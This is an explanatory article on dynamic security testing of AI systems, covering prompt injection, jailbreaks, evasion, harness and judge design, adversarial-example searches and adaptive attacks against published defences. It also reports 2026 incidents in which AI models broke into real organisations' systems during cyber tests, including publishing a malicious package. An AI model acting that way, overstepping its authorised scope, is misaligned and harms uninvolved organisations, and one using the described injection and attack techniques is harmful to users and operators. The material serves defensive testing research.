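# Dynamic Security Testing of AI Systems: Adversarial Tests, Resource Limits and Behavioural Anomaly Detection

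## Static checks, running tests and the attacks they look for

Dynamic security testing of an AI system means running the system under attack, with scarce resources or under restrictions, and judging it by what it does. The term comes from ordinary software security, where a dynamic test runs a program and a static check examines its code, files or settings without running it. Both methods apply to AI systems, but much of an AI system's behaviour comes from a trained model rather than rules written by a programmer, so testers learn less from reading its code than they would with other software.

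### Reading code and running it

*Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares a static scanner to a human code reviewer because both examine the code as written. The guidelines include a flaw that static scanning is well suited to finding, a password typed into the source code. A tool can search for one because the functions that take passwords have recognisable interfaces. A running test is unlikely to uncover it because, until somebody guesses the password, the program behaves like one without it.

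Static tools frequently miss configuration problems because the settings are not in the code, according to *Source Code Analysis Tools* from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Suppose a web shop's code checks each visitor's login before opening the order records, but an administrator has switched the check off on the live server. A scanner passes the code because the code is correct, while a tester who requests the records without logging in finds the problem immediately.

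Static tools raise many false alarms because a suspicious line may be harmless in context. Dynamic tests raise few because the crash or leak has actually happened, but they cover only the inputs that somebody tried. Black and colleagues point out that nobody can execute all possible inputs except for programs with the tiniest input spaces. A system that accepts any text has far too many possible inputs to test them all.

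*Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) traces the use of random input to expose faults to the 1950s, when programmers fed programs in on punch cards. The word "fuzz" and the first systematic study came later. In his *Foreword for Fuzz Testing Book*, Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, dates the idea to autumn 1988, when he was working from home over a telephone line and a thunderstorm put stray characters into his commands, crashing ordinary programs. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, then fed random characters to 88 standard programs, and between 24.5% and 33.3% of them crashed or hung, depending on the version of the UNIX operating system. The study counted only crashes and hangs as failures, so a program that finished with a wrong answer passed. That rule made the test very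 easy to run, but it is of little use for AI systems, which can do harm without crashing, for example by sending an email to the wrong person.

Later fuzzers added feedback. They generate inputs, observe what the program does and use the observations to choose better inputs. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) contrasts this loop with examining code as a static artifact. Many searches for inputs that defeat AI models use the same loop.

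Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) continued the Miller group's fuzzing work in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*. They fuzzed ten Linux utilities and new versions that an AI coding agent had written from the manuals. They found 24 distinct failures, 19 in the human-written versions and 5 in the AI-written ones. Three of those five came from shared libraries that the programs load, so a review of only the new code would have missed them. One of the three is triggered by a search pattern with 27 consecutive repetition operators, which can require more than 100 GB of memory to process.

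Web scanners brought dynamic testing to sites whose code the tester cannot see. *Web Application Security Assessment by Fault Injection and Behavior Monitoring* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2003) describes a scanner that crawls a running site for forms, submits crafted text and examines the replies for signs that the text reached the database as a command, a flaw called SQL injection. The scanner must also fill in the other fields plausibly, because if the site rejects the form for an empty password box, the crafted text never reaches the vulnerable code and the site looks safe. *SecuBat* (2006) searched for general classes of flaw, whereas other scanners relied on long lists of specific known flaws.

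### The systems, and one example

Four kinds of AI system recur in this field. A classifier assigns an input to a category, such as marking a card payment as fraudulent or legitimate. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A retrieval system searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to a language model's input, so that the model can use them in its answer. An agent is a model that acts in several steps by calling tools. A tool call is the model's request to a program, such as one that reads a file.

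A retailer might use an agent for customer support. The agent reads each new ticket, searches a collection of manuals, policies and past cases, and emails the customer. The language model alone could do nothing worse than write bad text, but its tools let it read tickets written by strangers, retrieve past cases, some of which contain details that other customers must not see, and send information out of the company by email. Most of the attacks described below can reach even this simple agent.

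### What learned behaviour does to testing

In traditional software, program logic specifies most of the behaviour. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes the addition of learned behaviour as the defining change in AI-enabled systems. No line of the support agent's code specifies what to do when a caller claims to be another customer's husband and wants her address. The agent's response depends on the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and on the text surrounding the request, so a reviewer could read every file in the project and still not know what the agent would do.

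The outcome of a test can also vary between runs. Language models commonly choose each next piece of text partly by chance, and retrieved documents or earlier messages change the probabilities, so a ticket that got a safe reply in the morning may get an unsafe one in the afternoon. Because a single run is weak evidence, OWASP's *AI security testing*, part of the organisation's AI Exchange guide, asks testers to run a test several times and, for agents, to report rates instead of a single pass or fail.

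The third change is that instructions and data reach the model together, as text in one context. This text includes the retailer's instructions, the customer's ticket, the retrieved documents and the results of tool calls. SQL injection exploits a similar confusion, since text from a name field becomes part of a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent it by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A language model has no equally firm boundary between the two. Developers can mark which text is an instruction and which is data, but the model follows those marks only as far as it has been trained to.

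So an attacker may not need to break in anywhere. Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe an assistant that ranks alerts for a company's security team. An attacker plants text in material that the assistant later retrieves, without stealing a password or exploiting a server. The assistant treats the text as an instruction and downgrades a serious incident, and no human analyst hears of it. Allahbakhsh and colleagues would count this as a penetration of the system on four conditions: a feasible path for the attacker, a stated threat model (who the attacker is and what they can do), behaviour that a tester can observe, and the violation of something the system was meant to achieve. Under these conditions, not every mistake a model makes counts as a penetration. If the support agent misstates a returns deadline, that is an error, but it becomes a security finding if a customer can cause the misstatement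 on purpose and the retailer loses by it.

### Three ways of testing the same agent

OWASP distinguishes AI security testing from two practices that are easily confused with it. In conventional security testing, or penetration testing, people simulate attackers and try to defeat the protections of an ordinary computer system. Model performance validation runs the model on inputs with known correct outputs and measures how well it does. AI security testing simulates attacks on the model itself, and OWASP treats it as part of AI red teaming, the wider practice of deliberately provoking failures.

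A penetration tester would try to reach the support agent's ticket database through a badly protected server. A validation team would run old tickets through the agent and compare its replies with those sent by experienced staff. OWASP also treats validation as a security check, because worse results may reveal that someone has tampered with the model or its training data. However, testing with ordinary tickets will not reveal tampering that takes effect only on a rare phrase.

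The AI security tester writes a hostile ticket. In OWASP's example, the ticket contains an instruction to fetch the main database password and include it in the reply, written in white text on a white background that a human reader would overlook. An automatic check accompanies the ticket and records a failure if the agent calls the tool that retrieves passwords and then any tool that sends data outside. A penetration test could easily miss this vulnerability because the ticket form, the agent's account and the email server all worked as designed.

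### The attacks

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Changes an input so that a model gives a wrong output | A spammer respells a few words and the spam filter passes the message |
| Jailbreak | Gets a model to produce what it learned in training to refuse | A user presents a request for malicious code as part of a novel, and a chatbot writes the code |
| Direct prompt injection | Types an instruction that diverts the model from its task | A visitor orders a car dealer's chatbot to offer an absurd price, and it does |
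| Indirect prompt injection | Puts the instruction in a document, web page or tool result | A manual in the support agent's collection contains a line that makes the agent copy its emails to an outsider |
| Data leakage | Draws out information that the system should keep to itself | The support agent quotes one customer's address to another |
| Model extraction | Copies a model by collecting its answers | A rival submits thousands of payments to a fraud classifier and trains a copy on the verdicts |
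| Resource exhaustion | Makes the system spend so much time, memory or money that service suffers | A two-line ticket sets the support agent comparing every document with every other |

Other sources classify these attacks differently. OWASP's *Input threats* lists evasion, prompt injection, extraction of sensitive data, model exfiltration and resource exhaustion, and OWASP's test procedure counts jailbreak attempts as prompt injections. Keeping jailbreaks separate is useful in practice because a jailbreaker wants content that the model should give nobody, while an attacker using injection may want something harmless in itself, such as forwarding an email, which is wrong only because a stranger ordered it. A model that refuses every request for malicious code may still forward the email. Leakage is a result that an attacker can achieve in several ways, including injection.

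A hostile ticket counts as an indirect injection when the agent fetches it with a tool, even though the customer wrote it. If the customer typed the same words into a chat window, the injection would be direct. The tester has to place the text according to which type is being tested, because the two routes may pass through different filters.

Resource exhaustion has the longest history outside AI. Black and colleagues warn developers that an attacker may cause a load many orders of magnitude higher than any in normal use. A small input can be enough, as the 27 operators in the fuzzing study show. The same is true of an agent, because one sentence in plain language can set off a long chain of searches and tool calls.

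All of these attacks target a system already in use. Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the training data or the model before deployment. NIST's taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A running test comes too late to prevent poisoning, but it may detect the effects.

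### What the attacker knows

An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate how each small change to an input would shift the output, and use this to search for inputs that fool the model. OWASP calls this a perfect-knowledge attack, but the common name is "white-box". In a zero-knowledge or black-box attack, the attacker sees only the outputs and has to work by trial and error. The third approach uses a surrogate, which is a substitute model for the same or a similar task. The attacker has full access to the surrogate, finds inputs that fool it, and tries them on the real target.

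OWASP gives the example of a model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The tester skips the perfect-knowledge attack because outsiders seem very unlikely to steal the weights. The tester then searches for adversarial inputs using only the model's outputs and finds some wrong answers, but they are either harmless or depend on images that no attacker could realistically supply. Next, the tester finds a database of horse photographs with ages, trains a surrogate model on it, and searches for inputs that fool the surrogate. Some of these also fool the real model, one with unacceptable consequences, so the system fails the test. Keeping the weights secret was not enough, because an experienced attacker could build a good enough substitute in a few days.

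The example also shows that a tester stops searching when the expected attacker would no longer be able or willing to continue. If the model's weights are public, that attacker has them, so the tester should use them too. A retailer that rents its language model from another company can see only the model's outputs, but it knows its own instructions, tools and permissions completely. A cautious tester assumes that some attacker will eventually work those out.

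### Three questions for a running system

To test whether the support agent resists attack, the tester plants hostile text in tickets and documents and checks whether any private record leaves the company.

An agent can avoid leaking anything by answering nobody, so a tester also has to check that the system keeps working under limits and controls. The tester sends it ordinary tickets while memory is short, traffic is heavy or a new filter is blocking suspicious messages, and counts how many customers still get a correct reply in reasonable time. OWASP calls tests on benign input essential for this reason.

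The retailer approved a particular combination of model, instructions, documents and tools. Any of these may change afterwards, sometimes without notice if another company runs the model. The retailer therefore needs to record how the agent behaves at approval, before anything changes, so that it can compare later behaviour with that record.

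## Setting up the system under test and recognising a failure

A test harness is the program that delivers attacks to a system and records the results. For the retailer's support agent, the harness takes a hostile ticket from a prepared list, or from a program that writes new ones, and submits it through the form that customers use. The agent works on the ticket until it finishes or runs out of time. Meanwhile the harness stores every retrieved document, tool call, reply and error in order as a trace of the session. A judge (the rule, program, model or person that decides whether the attack succeeded) then examines the trace and the state of the database and mail server. Finally the harness restores the starting state for the next trial.

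### Testing what customers use

OWASP asks testers to send attacks through the whole system's interface rather than directly to the model, with the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. Pasting the hostile ticket straight into the language model may cause a false alarm, since a filter in the production system might have removed the hidden text. It can also miss a real flaw, because without the password tool the model cannot fetch a password even if it would follow the ticket's instructions. For attacks that arrive in documents or tool results, OWASP suggests a test interface that sends the text along the path untrusted data normally takes.

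Testing single parts still helps locate a fault. OWASP recommends sending forged tool calls directly to the program that checks permissions, with no model involved. If a sentence in the prompt is the only thing keeping the support agent away from the password, the forged call will succeed. Testers should also confirm beforehand that each control works under normal conditions. Otherwise they cannot tell a filter that fails under attack from one that never worked.

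The order in which an agent's tools are listed can change the results of a test. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, reran a benchmark of 400 attacks in which an agent sees a harmful tool listed beside its legitimate ones. They changed only the hash seed, a number that affects how Python orders certain collections and that here determined the order of the tools. For one agent, built on the model Llama-3.1-8B, 59 of the 400 verdicts differed between two seeds. Changes in opposite directions cancelled out, so the overall attack success rate moved by at most five points for any agent, and a tester watching only that rate would have noticed little. Sorting the tool list forwards instead of backwards raised the rate by up to 19 points, because the benchmark's naming convention then put the attackers' tools first. The retailer's harness should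 therefore list the tools in the same order as production.

### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

The surest evidence of a failure is a change in the system or a forbidden tool call. *Your Harness is Not Secure* (2025), a benchmark for agents that type commands into a computer, runs separate commands after the agent has finished, for example to check whether a target file has been deleted. The agent's account is weaker evidence because it may report a deletion that never happened.

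But the final state can hide a partial failure. Suppose the support agent fetches the password and tries to email it, but an outgoing filter blocks the message. Nothing has leaked, yet the trace shows that the model followed the attacker's instructions and only the filter prevented a leak. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that four of five benchmarks rely mainly on fixed checks of text, system state or function calls, and argues for examining the whole sequence of actions.

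A canary is a harmless unique marker whose appearance in the wrong place proves a leak. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) planted invented but realistically formatted credentials in files and databases that agents could read. Their harness recorded every tool call and searched for the same strings in whatever the agent wrote elsewhere, so nobody had to interpret the output. The tests involved no attacker, only office jobs such as moving a project or writing a report, yet the five models copied credentials across a boundary in 11.5% to 41.3% of the runs where they could have left them out. The search needs an exact match with the marker or a substantial piece of it, so it would miss a secret that the agent encoded first.

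Text patterns are less reliable because a harmless reply may match them. One of OWASP's examples pairs a request for somebody's phone number with a search for any series of digits. Support replies often contain order numbers, so this rule would raise many false alarms at the retailer. The tester can do better with a canary, by inventing an employee with a unique phone number and searching for that number.

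OWASP's advice is to pair each attack with its own detector where possible, so that the test can run automatically. For the support agent, the pairs might look like this:

| Attack | Paired detector | Kind of judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a ticket asks for the database password | The agent calls the password tool and then any tool that sends data out | Tool calls |
| A manual contains an order to copy emails to an outsider | The test mail server holds a message to anyone except the customer | System state |
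| A customer asks about another customer's case | A marker planted in that case appears in the reply | Canary |
| A customer asks for login details | The reply contains text in the format of a company password | Text pattern |
| A customer asks for malicious code under cover of a fault report | A model grades the reply, and a person reads a sample | Judging model and human |

The first detector, OWASP's own, works even if the agent encodes or rewords the password, because it ignores the message text.

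No simple rule can separate harmful code from legitimate technical advice, so testers often have another language model judge the replies. This can work well on narrow questions. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phone apps, checks the final state first and uses a judging model only for runs that remain ambiguous. A human expert who labelled 76 of those runs agreed with the model on 70, and most of the disagreements were about whether the agent had read the planted text before it stopped.

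Judging whether a reply is harmful is harder. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automatic judges with human labels on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the task found 97% of the harmful replies, but 16.5% of the replies it flagged were harmless. Three general-purpose models, prompted to act as judges, found only 65%, 17% and 6% of the harmful replies. When Gao added only a sentence of refusal to the start of each harmful reply, these three models missed between 39% and 88% of the ones they had previously caught. They were small models with untuned prompts, so a leading model might do much better. Still, the judges varied so much that a reported success rate means little unless the tester also reports how the judge performed on labelled examples.

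In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies to attacks, all of which one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. The labellers rated only 1,437 of them harmful. On a balanced selection, where guessing would be right half the time, four other judges did only slightly better than guessing on average. The selection was unusually hard because the study left out replies that the first judge had passed, most of them refusals, so accuracy over all replies would be higher. But a reported attack success rate is based on the flagged replies, so errors among them matter most.

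These errors accumulate when an attack makes many attempts. One attack in the study made up to 10,000 per request. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in a thousand, 10,000 harmless replies would produce about ten false successes, and one is enough for the attack on that request to count as successful. Adding judges does not reliably fix this, since Schwinn and colleagues found kinds of request on which the judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong.

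All these judges are measured against human judgements, but people are slow and make mistakes too. Gao's two annotators disagreed on five of the 80 altered replies they checked, and in two of those cases the opening refusal had misled one of them. A sensible harness uses fixed detectors wherever it can and a judging model for the rest, and a person reads a sample of the replies the judging model passed as well as those it failed.

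It also needs a third verdict, "inconclusive". Bounite and Iklassov found runs in which the model server had rejected every request and the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0%. Inactive agents distort the count too. In the case where one defence had its largest effect, 69% of the attacks it stopped ended without the agent calling any tool.

### AVISE, an automated harness

*AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) describes an open-source harness built from interchangeable modules. A connector handles communication with the target, a security evaluation test contains the attack, evaluators judge the replies, and a report generator writes up the results. For each test, an execution engine loads the configuration, runs the attack, evaluates the output and produces the report. A user can run the same attack on a different system by replacing only the connector. The user also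 chooses how often to repeat a test, and the report includes a warning if there were fewer than 100 runs.

Lempinen and colleagues demonstrated their harness with 25 scripted conversations in which the user pretends to want to prevent a crime. In one, the user poses as a teacher who suspects students of making a fake passport, and gradually leads the model to explain how they would do it. The harness ran each script twice on nine open models, once as written and once with a small language model rewriting each message after the first to fit the target's last reply. The same small model also judged whether the attacks succeeded. With rewriting, it rated 8% to 84% of the conversations as successful, depending on the target.

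Lempinen and colleagues then read the logs themselves. They found 19 real successes in 225 conversations with the fixed script and 108 with rewriting. All nine models were vulnerable, and the fixed script alone would have missed most of the problem. The judge was right on 92% of the rewritten conversations and 79% of the fixed ones, but only 16 of the 60 successes it reported in the fixed ones were real. For Nemotron 3 Nano, the human check confirmed one of 13 reported successes.

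Lempinen and colleagues attribute the false alarms to conversations that drifted from the script, which the judge's instructions did not anticipate. A tester who changes the attack should therefore check the judge again, even if the targets are the same. The demonstration also ran each conversation only once per condition. Its targets were models with default settings, without the filters and tools of a deployed product, so the results do not show how a product built on one of them would perform.

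### Keeping the test contained

A realistic test of the support agent needs its real tools, but a successful attack must not leak real customers' addresses. The retailer can keep the production prompts, filters and permissions and replace the systems the tools connect to. The replacement mail server stores messages without delivering them, the replacement database contains invented customers, and the passwords don't give access to any system. Network rules block all other outgoing connections.

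Between trials, the harness deletes the hostile tickets, rebuilds the search index and clears anything the agent has saved. Li and colleagues rebuilt their agents' workspace from scratch before every task and ran automatic checks for contamination. Without a reset, a tester could count one successful attack several times, or blame a harmless ticket for an instruction left by a previous ticket.

### The 2026 incidents

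Containment matters even more when a test requires a model to break into a system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The incidents involved seven runs by four models, all in tests built by the same outside partner.

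Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed in July that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), dated July 30, traces the open connection to a misunderstanding with the partner company, Irregular. Checking the network paths carefully beforehand and monitoring the logs live could have revealed the problem sooner. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could search for the secret.

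In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose domain name matched the fictional target's name. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model broke into another company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The fourth incident, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search missed it, and a later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar severity.

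In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything was simulated. It withdrew that interpretation in September and now attributes the conduct to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which the models dismissed or misread evidence that the systems were real.

The best evidence comes from replaying parts of the runs with altered information. When researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that its surroundings were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same tool results one at a time without the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered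 it. The research model continued its attack in most replays, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task. It was assessing its own models, but has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems. The two explanations are compatible, because either a closed network or better judgement by the models would have prevented the attacks on real organisations.

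The incidents also exposed a weakness in models used as judges. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after a run, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. A rule that flagged any outside connection would not have depended on that reasoning. Deliberately enabling internet access brings the same danger. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute with such access, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

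Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) acknowledges that the tests had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the way the environment was configured. The company now asks partners to block internet access by default, allow a connection only to the model's own interface, and verify this before every evaluation. Partners should also have the model try to escape under close human supervision, and confirm that the task is solvable, because an agent that cannot reach its target tends to look for other routes. A live monitor should end any run that leaves the agreed scope.

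Anthropic also wants prompts to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone has left the connection open, the claim is false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise, whereas the instruction still applies. Before each session, the retailer's own harness can try to reach an outside address from the agent's environment and stop the session from starting if it succeeds.

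## Generating adversarial inputs

A tester can calculate adversarial inputs for a classifier by starting with an ordinary input and changing it slightly, again and again, until the classifier gives a wrong answer. Language models are harder to search this way because words can't be changed by small amounts. Testers instead get inputs from collections of known attacks, programs that rewrite those attacks, and people.

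### Searching with the model's weights

The tester first has to decide how much an input may change, because changing enough pixels can turn any photograph of a cat into a photograph of a dog. The limit, written ε, is usually set on a norm, which measures the size of the change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one feature. With ε = 0.03, an attacker may alter every pixel of an image, but none by more than 3% of the brightness range. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it allows a few large changes if the rest are small. The L0 norm is the number of features changed by any amount.

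Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, state the condition formally. If a classifier gets the input $x$ right, then $\hat{x}$ is an adversarial example for it when

$$\arg\max_k f_k(\hat{x}) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\hat{x}-x\|_p \le \epsilon$$

Here $f_k$ is the classifier's score for class $k$, $y$ is the correct class and $p$ specifies the norm. The first part means that a wrong class gets the highest score, and the second means that the change stays within the limit. The altered input must also be valid. For example, no pixel in an image can be darker than black.

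A tester who has the model's weights can search with projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update for each step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The input after $t$ steps is $x^t$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer gets worse. Its gradient, $\nabla_x L$, gives the rate at which the loss changes as each input feature increases. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each rate, +1 or −1, and $\alpha$ is the step size. $S$ is the set of permitted changes, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any result outside that set back to the nearest permitted point. The method is called "descent" because it descends the negative of the loss, which raises the loss itself.

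Suppose a fraud classifier uses two features, the amount of a payment ($x_1$) and the age of the customer's account ($x_2$), both scaled from 0 to 1. It calculates a score $s = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.3$ and flags the payment if $s$ is positive. A fraudulent payment at (0.6, 0.4) scores 0.3, so the classifier flags it. The attacker may change each feature by at most ε = 0.1 and moves in steps of α = 0.08. With the logistic loss, $L = \ln(1+e^{-s})$, the gradient is about (−0.85, 1.28). Its signs are (−1, +1), so the attacker should lower the amount and raise the account's age. One step leads to (0.52, 0.48), where the score is −0.1 and the payment goes through. A second step would reach (0.44, 0.56), which exceeds the 0.1 limit, so the projection moves it back to (0.5, 0.5), where the score is −0.2.

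For a linear classifier like this, the tester doesn't need to search. Changing each feature by up to ε can lower the score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 5ε, so changes smaller than 0.06 per feature cannot reverse the classification. A neural network has no such simple formula because its gradient differs from point to point, so PGD takes many small steps and testers usually run it from several random starting points.

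Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered closely, without extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated worse cases might exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

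Some defences make the gradient useless for finding adversarial inputs without removing those inputs, an effect called gradient masking. PGD then fails to find them, so the model wrongly appears robust.

### Searching without the weights

Andriushchenko and colleagues' Square Attack avoids this problem because it uses only the classifier's scores, not its gradients. The L-infinity version first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted in colour as far as ε allows. It then picks a square at random, shifts the colours inside it to one limit or the other, and submits the new image. If the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score has shrunk, the attack keeps the change. Otherwise, it discards the change. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. The attack stops when the classifier gives a wrong answer or the query limit is reached, which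 is typically 10,000.

On a standard set of photographs, Square Attack needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier method of its kind. On some benchmarks it also succeeded more often than attacks that used the model's weights. A tester who has the weights should therefore still run a query-based attack to check the results of gradient-based ones.

Thousands of near-identical queries are easy to notice, however, and OWASP's procedure includes testing whether the system can limit or stop such a search. An attacker can avoid most of these queries by training a substitute model. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes training substitutes with over 100,000 parameters from 2,000 queries, using only the labels that the target returned. An earlier attempt to recover the exact parameters of a much smaller network, which had 2,225,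 took 108,200 queries. The substitute can be a less exact copy because it only has to make similar mistakes. It can also be a different kind of model from the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that neural networks and logistic regression, a simple linear method, could each stand in for nearly every type of classifier in the study, with decision trees the exception.

The horse-age test described earlier succeeded in this way, using PGD to search for inputs on the surrogate. A query limit would hardly have helped, because the search ran on the tester's own computer. Not every input transfers to the real system, so testers need to confirm each one there.

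Transfer attacks are also usually weaker than PGD on the target itself, so testing with them alone can overestimate robustness. Mądry and colleagues trained an image classifier to resist attack. It classified 64% of small photographs correctly under transfer attacks but only 46% under the strongest attack with full access to the network.

### Whether a real attacker could produce the input

In the payment example, PGD found an evasion by making the account older. This satisfies the formal definition, but it doesn't help a fraudster, who can't backdate an account. The fraudster can split a payment into smaller ones, but if the amount alone falls by the permitted 0.1, the score is still 0.1 and the classifier still flags the payment.

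OWASP asks testers to set criteria for feasible inputs before they search for adversarial ones. The criteria depend on how the system collects its data. If images come straight from a low-resolution camera, an attacker is unlikely to control individual pixels, and lighting and noise may spoil a prepared input. An anomaly detector or a human reviewer may also catch an input that the classifier would accept. Where feasibility is in doubt, OWASP recommends a separate test, which might mean showing a printed picture to the actual camera.

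The norm can also exclude practical attacks. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by a large amount, so OWASP suggests a higher limit, or none, for changes confined to a small area. Other useful tests do not rely on small changes. For example, a tester can check whether the model mistakes a red balloon on a pavement for a stop sign. A report that gives only the success rate at a certain ε omits both kinds of test.

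### Collections of known attacks

For language models, testers usually begin with attacks that have worked before. OWASP's procedure starts with a public repository of attacks or the set supplied with a testing tool. The tester checks that the set covers the main strategies, such as overriding earlier instructions, confusing the model about who is speaking, and encoding a request so that a filter misses it. The tester sets aside attacks that would do no harm in this system even if they succeeded, but keeps them in case the system's use changes.

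The tester has to adapt a general collection of attacks to the retailer's support agent. An attack that makes a chatbot swear matters less here than one that makes the agent email a customer's file to a stranger. To write such attacks, the tester needs to know which tools the agent has and how an attacker could misuse each one.

The tester then varies each attack automatically by replacing words with synonyms, changing the format or encoding the text. According to OWASP, this essentially tests whether attacks can evade the filters. Passing mainly rules out attackers who make no effort, and OWASP gives it little credit because software for producing variations is easy to get.

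### Attacks that learn from the replies

Unlike a program that varies attacks in this way, an adaptive attack takes account of how the target responds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) describes most adaptive attacks as the same four-step loop: propose, score, select and update.

For the support agent, the proposer could be a language model that writes eight tickets, each with a hidden instruction to send a customer's file to an outsider. The harness submits them, and a scorer grades what the agent did. A ticket might get 1 out of 10 if the agent ignored the hidden instruction, and 6 if the agent opened the file but didn't send it. The loop keeps the highest-scoring tickets and returns them to the proposer with the agent's replies and the grades, and the proposer writes eight more.

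The grades matter because the proposer can't learn anything from a yes or no until its first success. Nasr and colleagues found that the probability of a particular reply was not a useful guide for their search either, so they had a separate model comment on each attempt and grade it from 1 to 10. But a scorer can be wrong, and an attack that learns from the score will exploit its errors. In one experiment, the attacker was supposed to make the target produce a certain phrase. It learned to repeat the phrase many times. This raised the score, because language models tend to continue repetitions, but revealed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their reported successes by hand.

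The loop can run on different kinds of search, or on people:

| Method | What the attacker needs to see | Cost | Variety of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | The model's weights | 256,000 queries to tune one 20-token ending | Low, since it edits a short string |
| Random search guided by a language model | Replies and tool calls | Up to 800 queries per goal | Wide in wording, format and language |
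| Reinforcement learning | Replies, sometimes with word probabilities | 32 sessions of five attempts per goal, plus training | Can shrink to a few templates |
| Human testers | Replies and tool calls | Over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes | Wide, but depends on who takes part |

Gradient search for language models adapts the method used on classifiers. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers. The tester can calculate a gradient for those numbers, but following it usually produces a list that matches no real token, and substituting a nearby real token may undo the gain. Nasr and colleagues consider current versions of gradient search unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

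Their random search is less random than Square Attack because a language model suggests the changes. It keeps successful attempts that differ in length and content, so that one early success doesn't dominate the search. The attacks it found used codes, poems, several languages and fake system messages, though none seemed to use a strategy new to the literature.

Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model's weights so that the kinds of attack that scored well become more likely. The model may then keep repeating whatever worked first, and repeated successes with the same trick give a tester only one finding. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the attacks from one such method were concentrated on two templates. Training an agent to resist them did not protect it from other attacks, and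 the success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

Human attackers did best in *The Attacker Moves Second*. At least one participant succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of model, defence and task, while the guided search succeeded on 69% of them. The comparison favours the humans, since many people tried each case and the search had only one run. Three participants attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, and a current one might do better.

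### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues used these methods against 12 published defences, choosing for each the attacks that seemed most likely to work. Some defences only changed the prompt, some trained the model on examples of attacks, some added a filter, and two relied on a secret that the attacker supposedly didn't know. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

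Many of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office jobs such as handling email and travel bookings while some of the text they read contains injections. These are some of the results for two models, comparing AgentDojo's fixed attack template with the guided search:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
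| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
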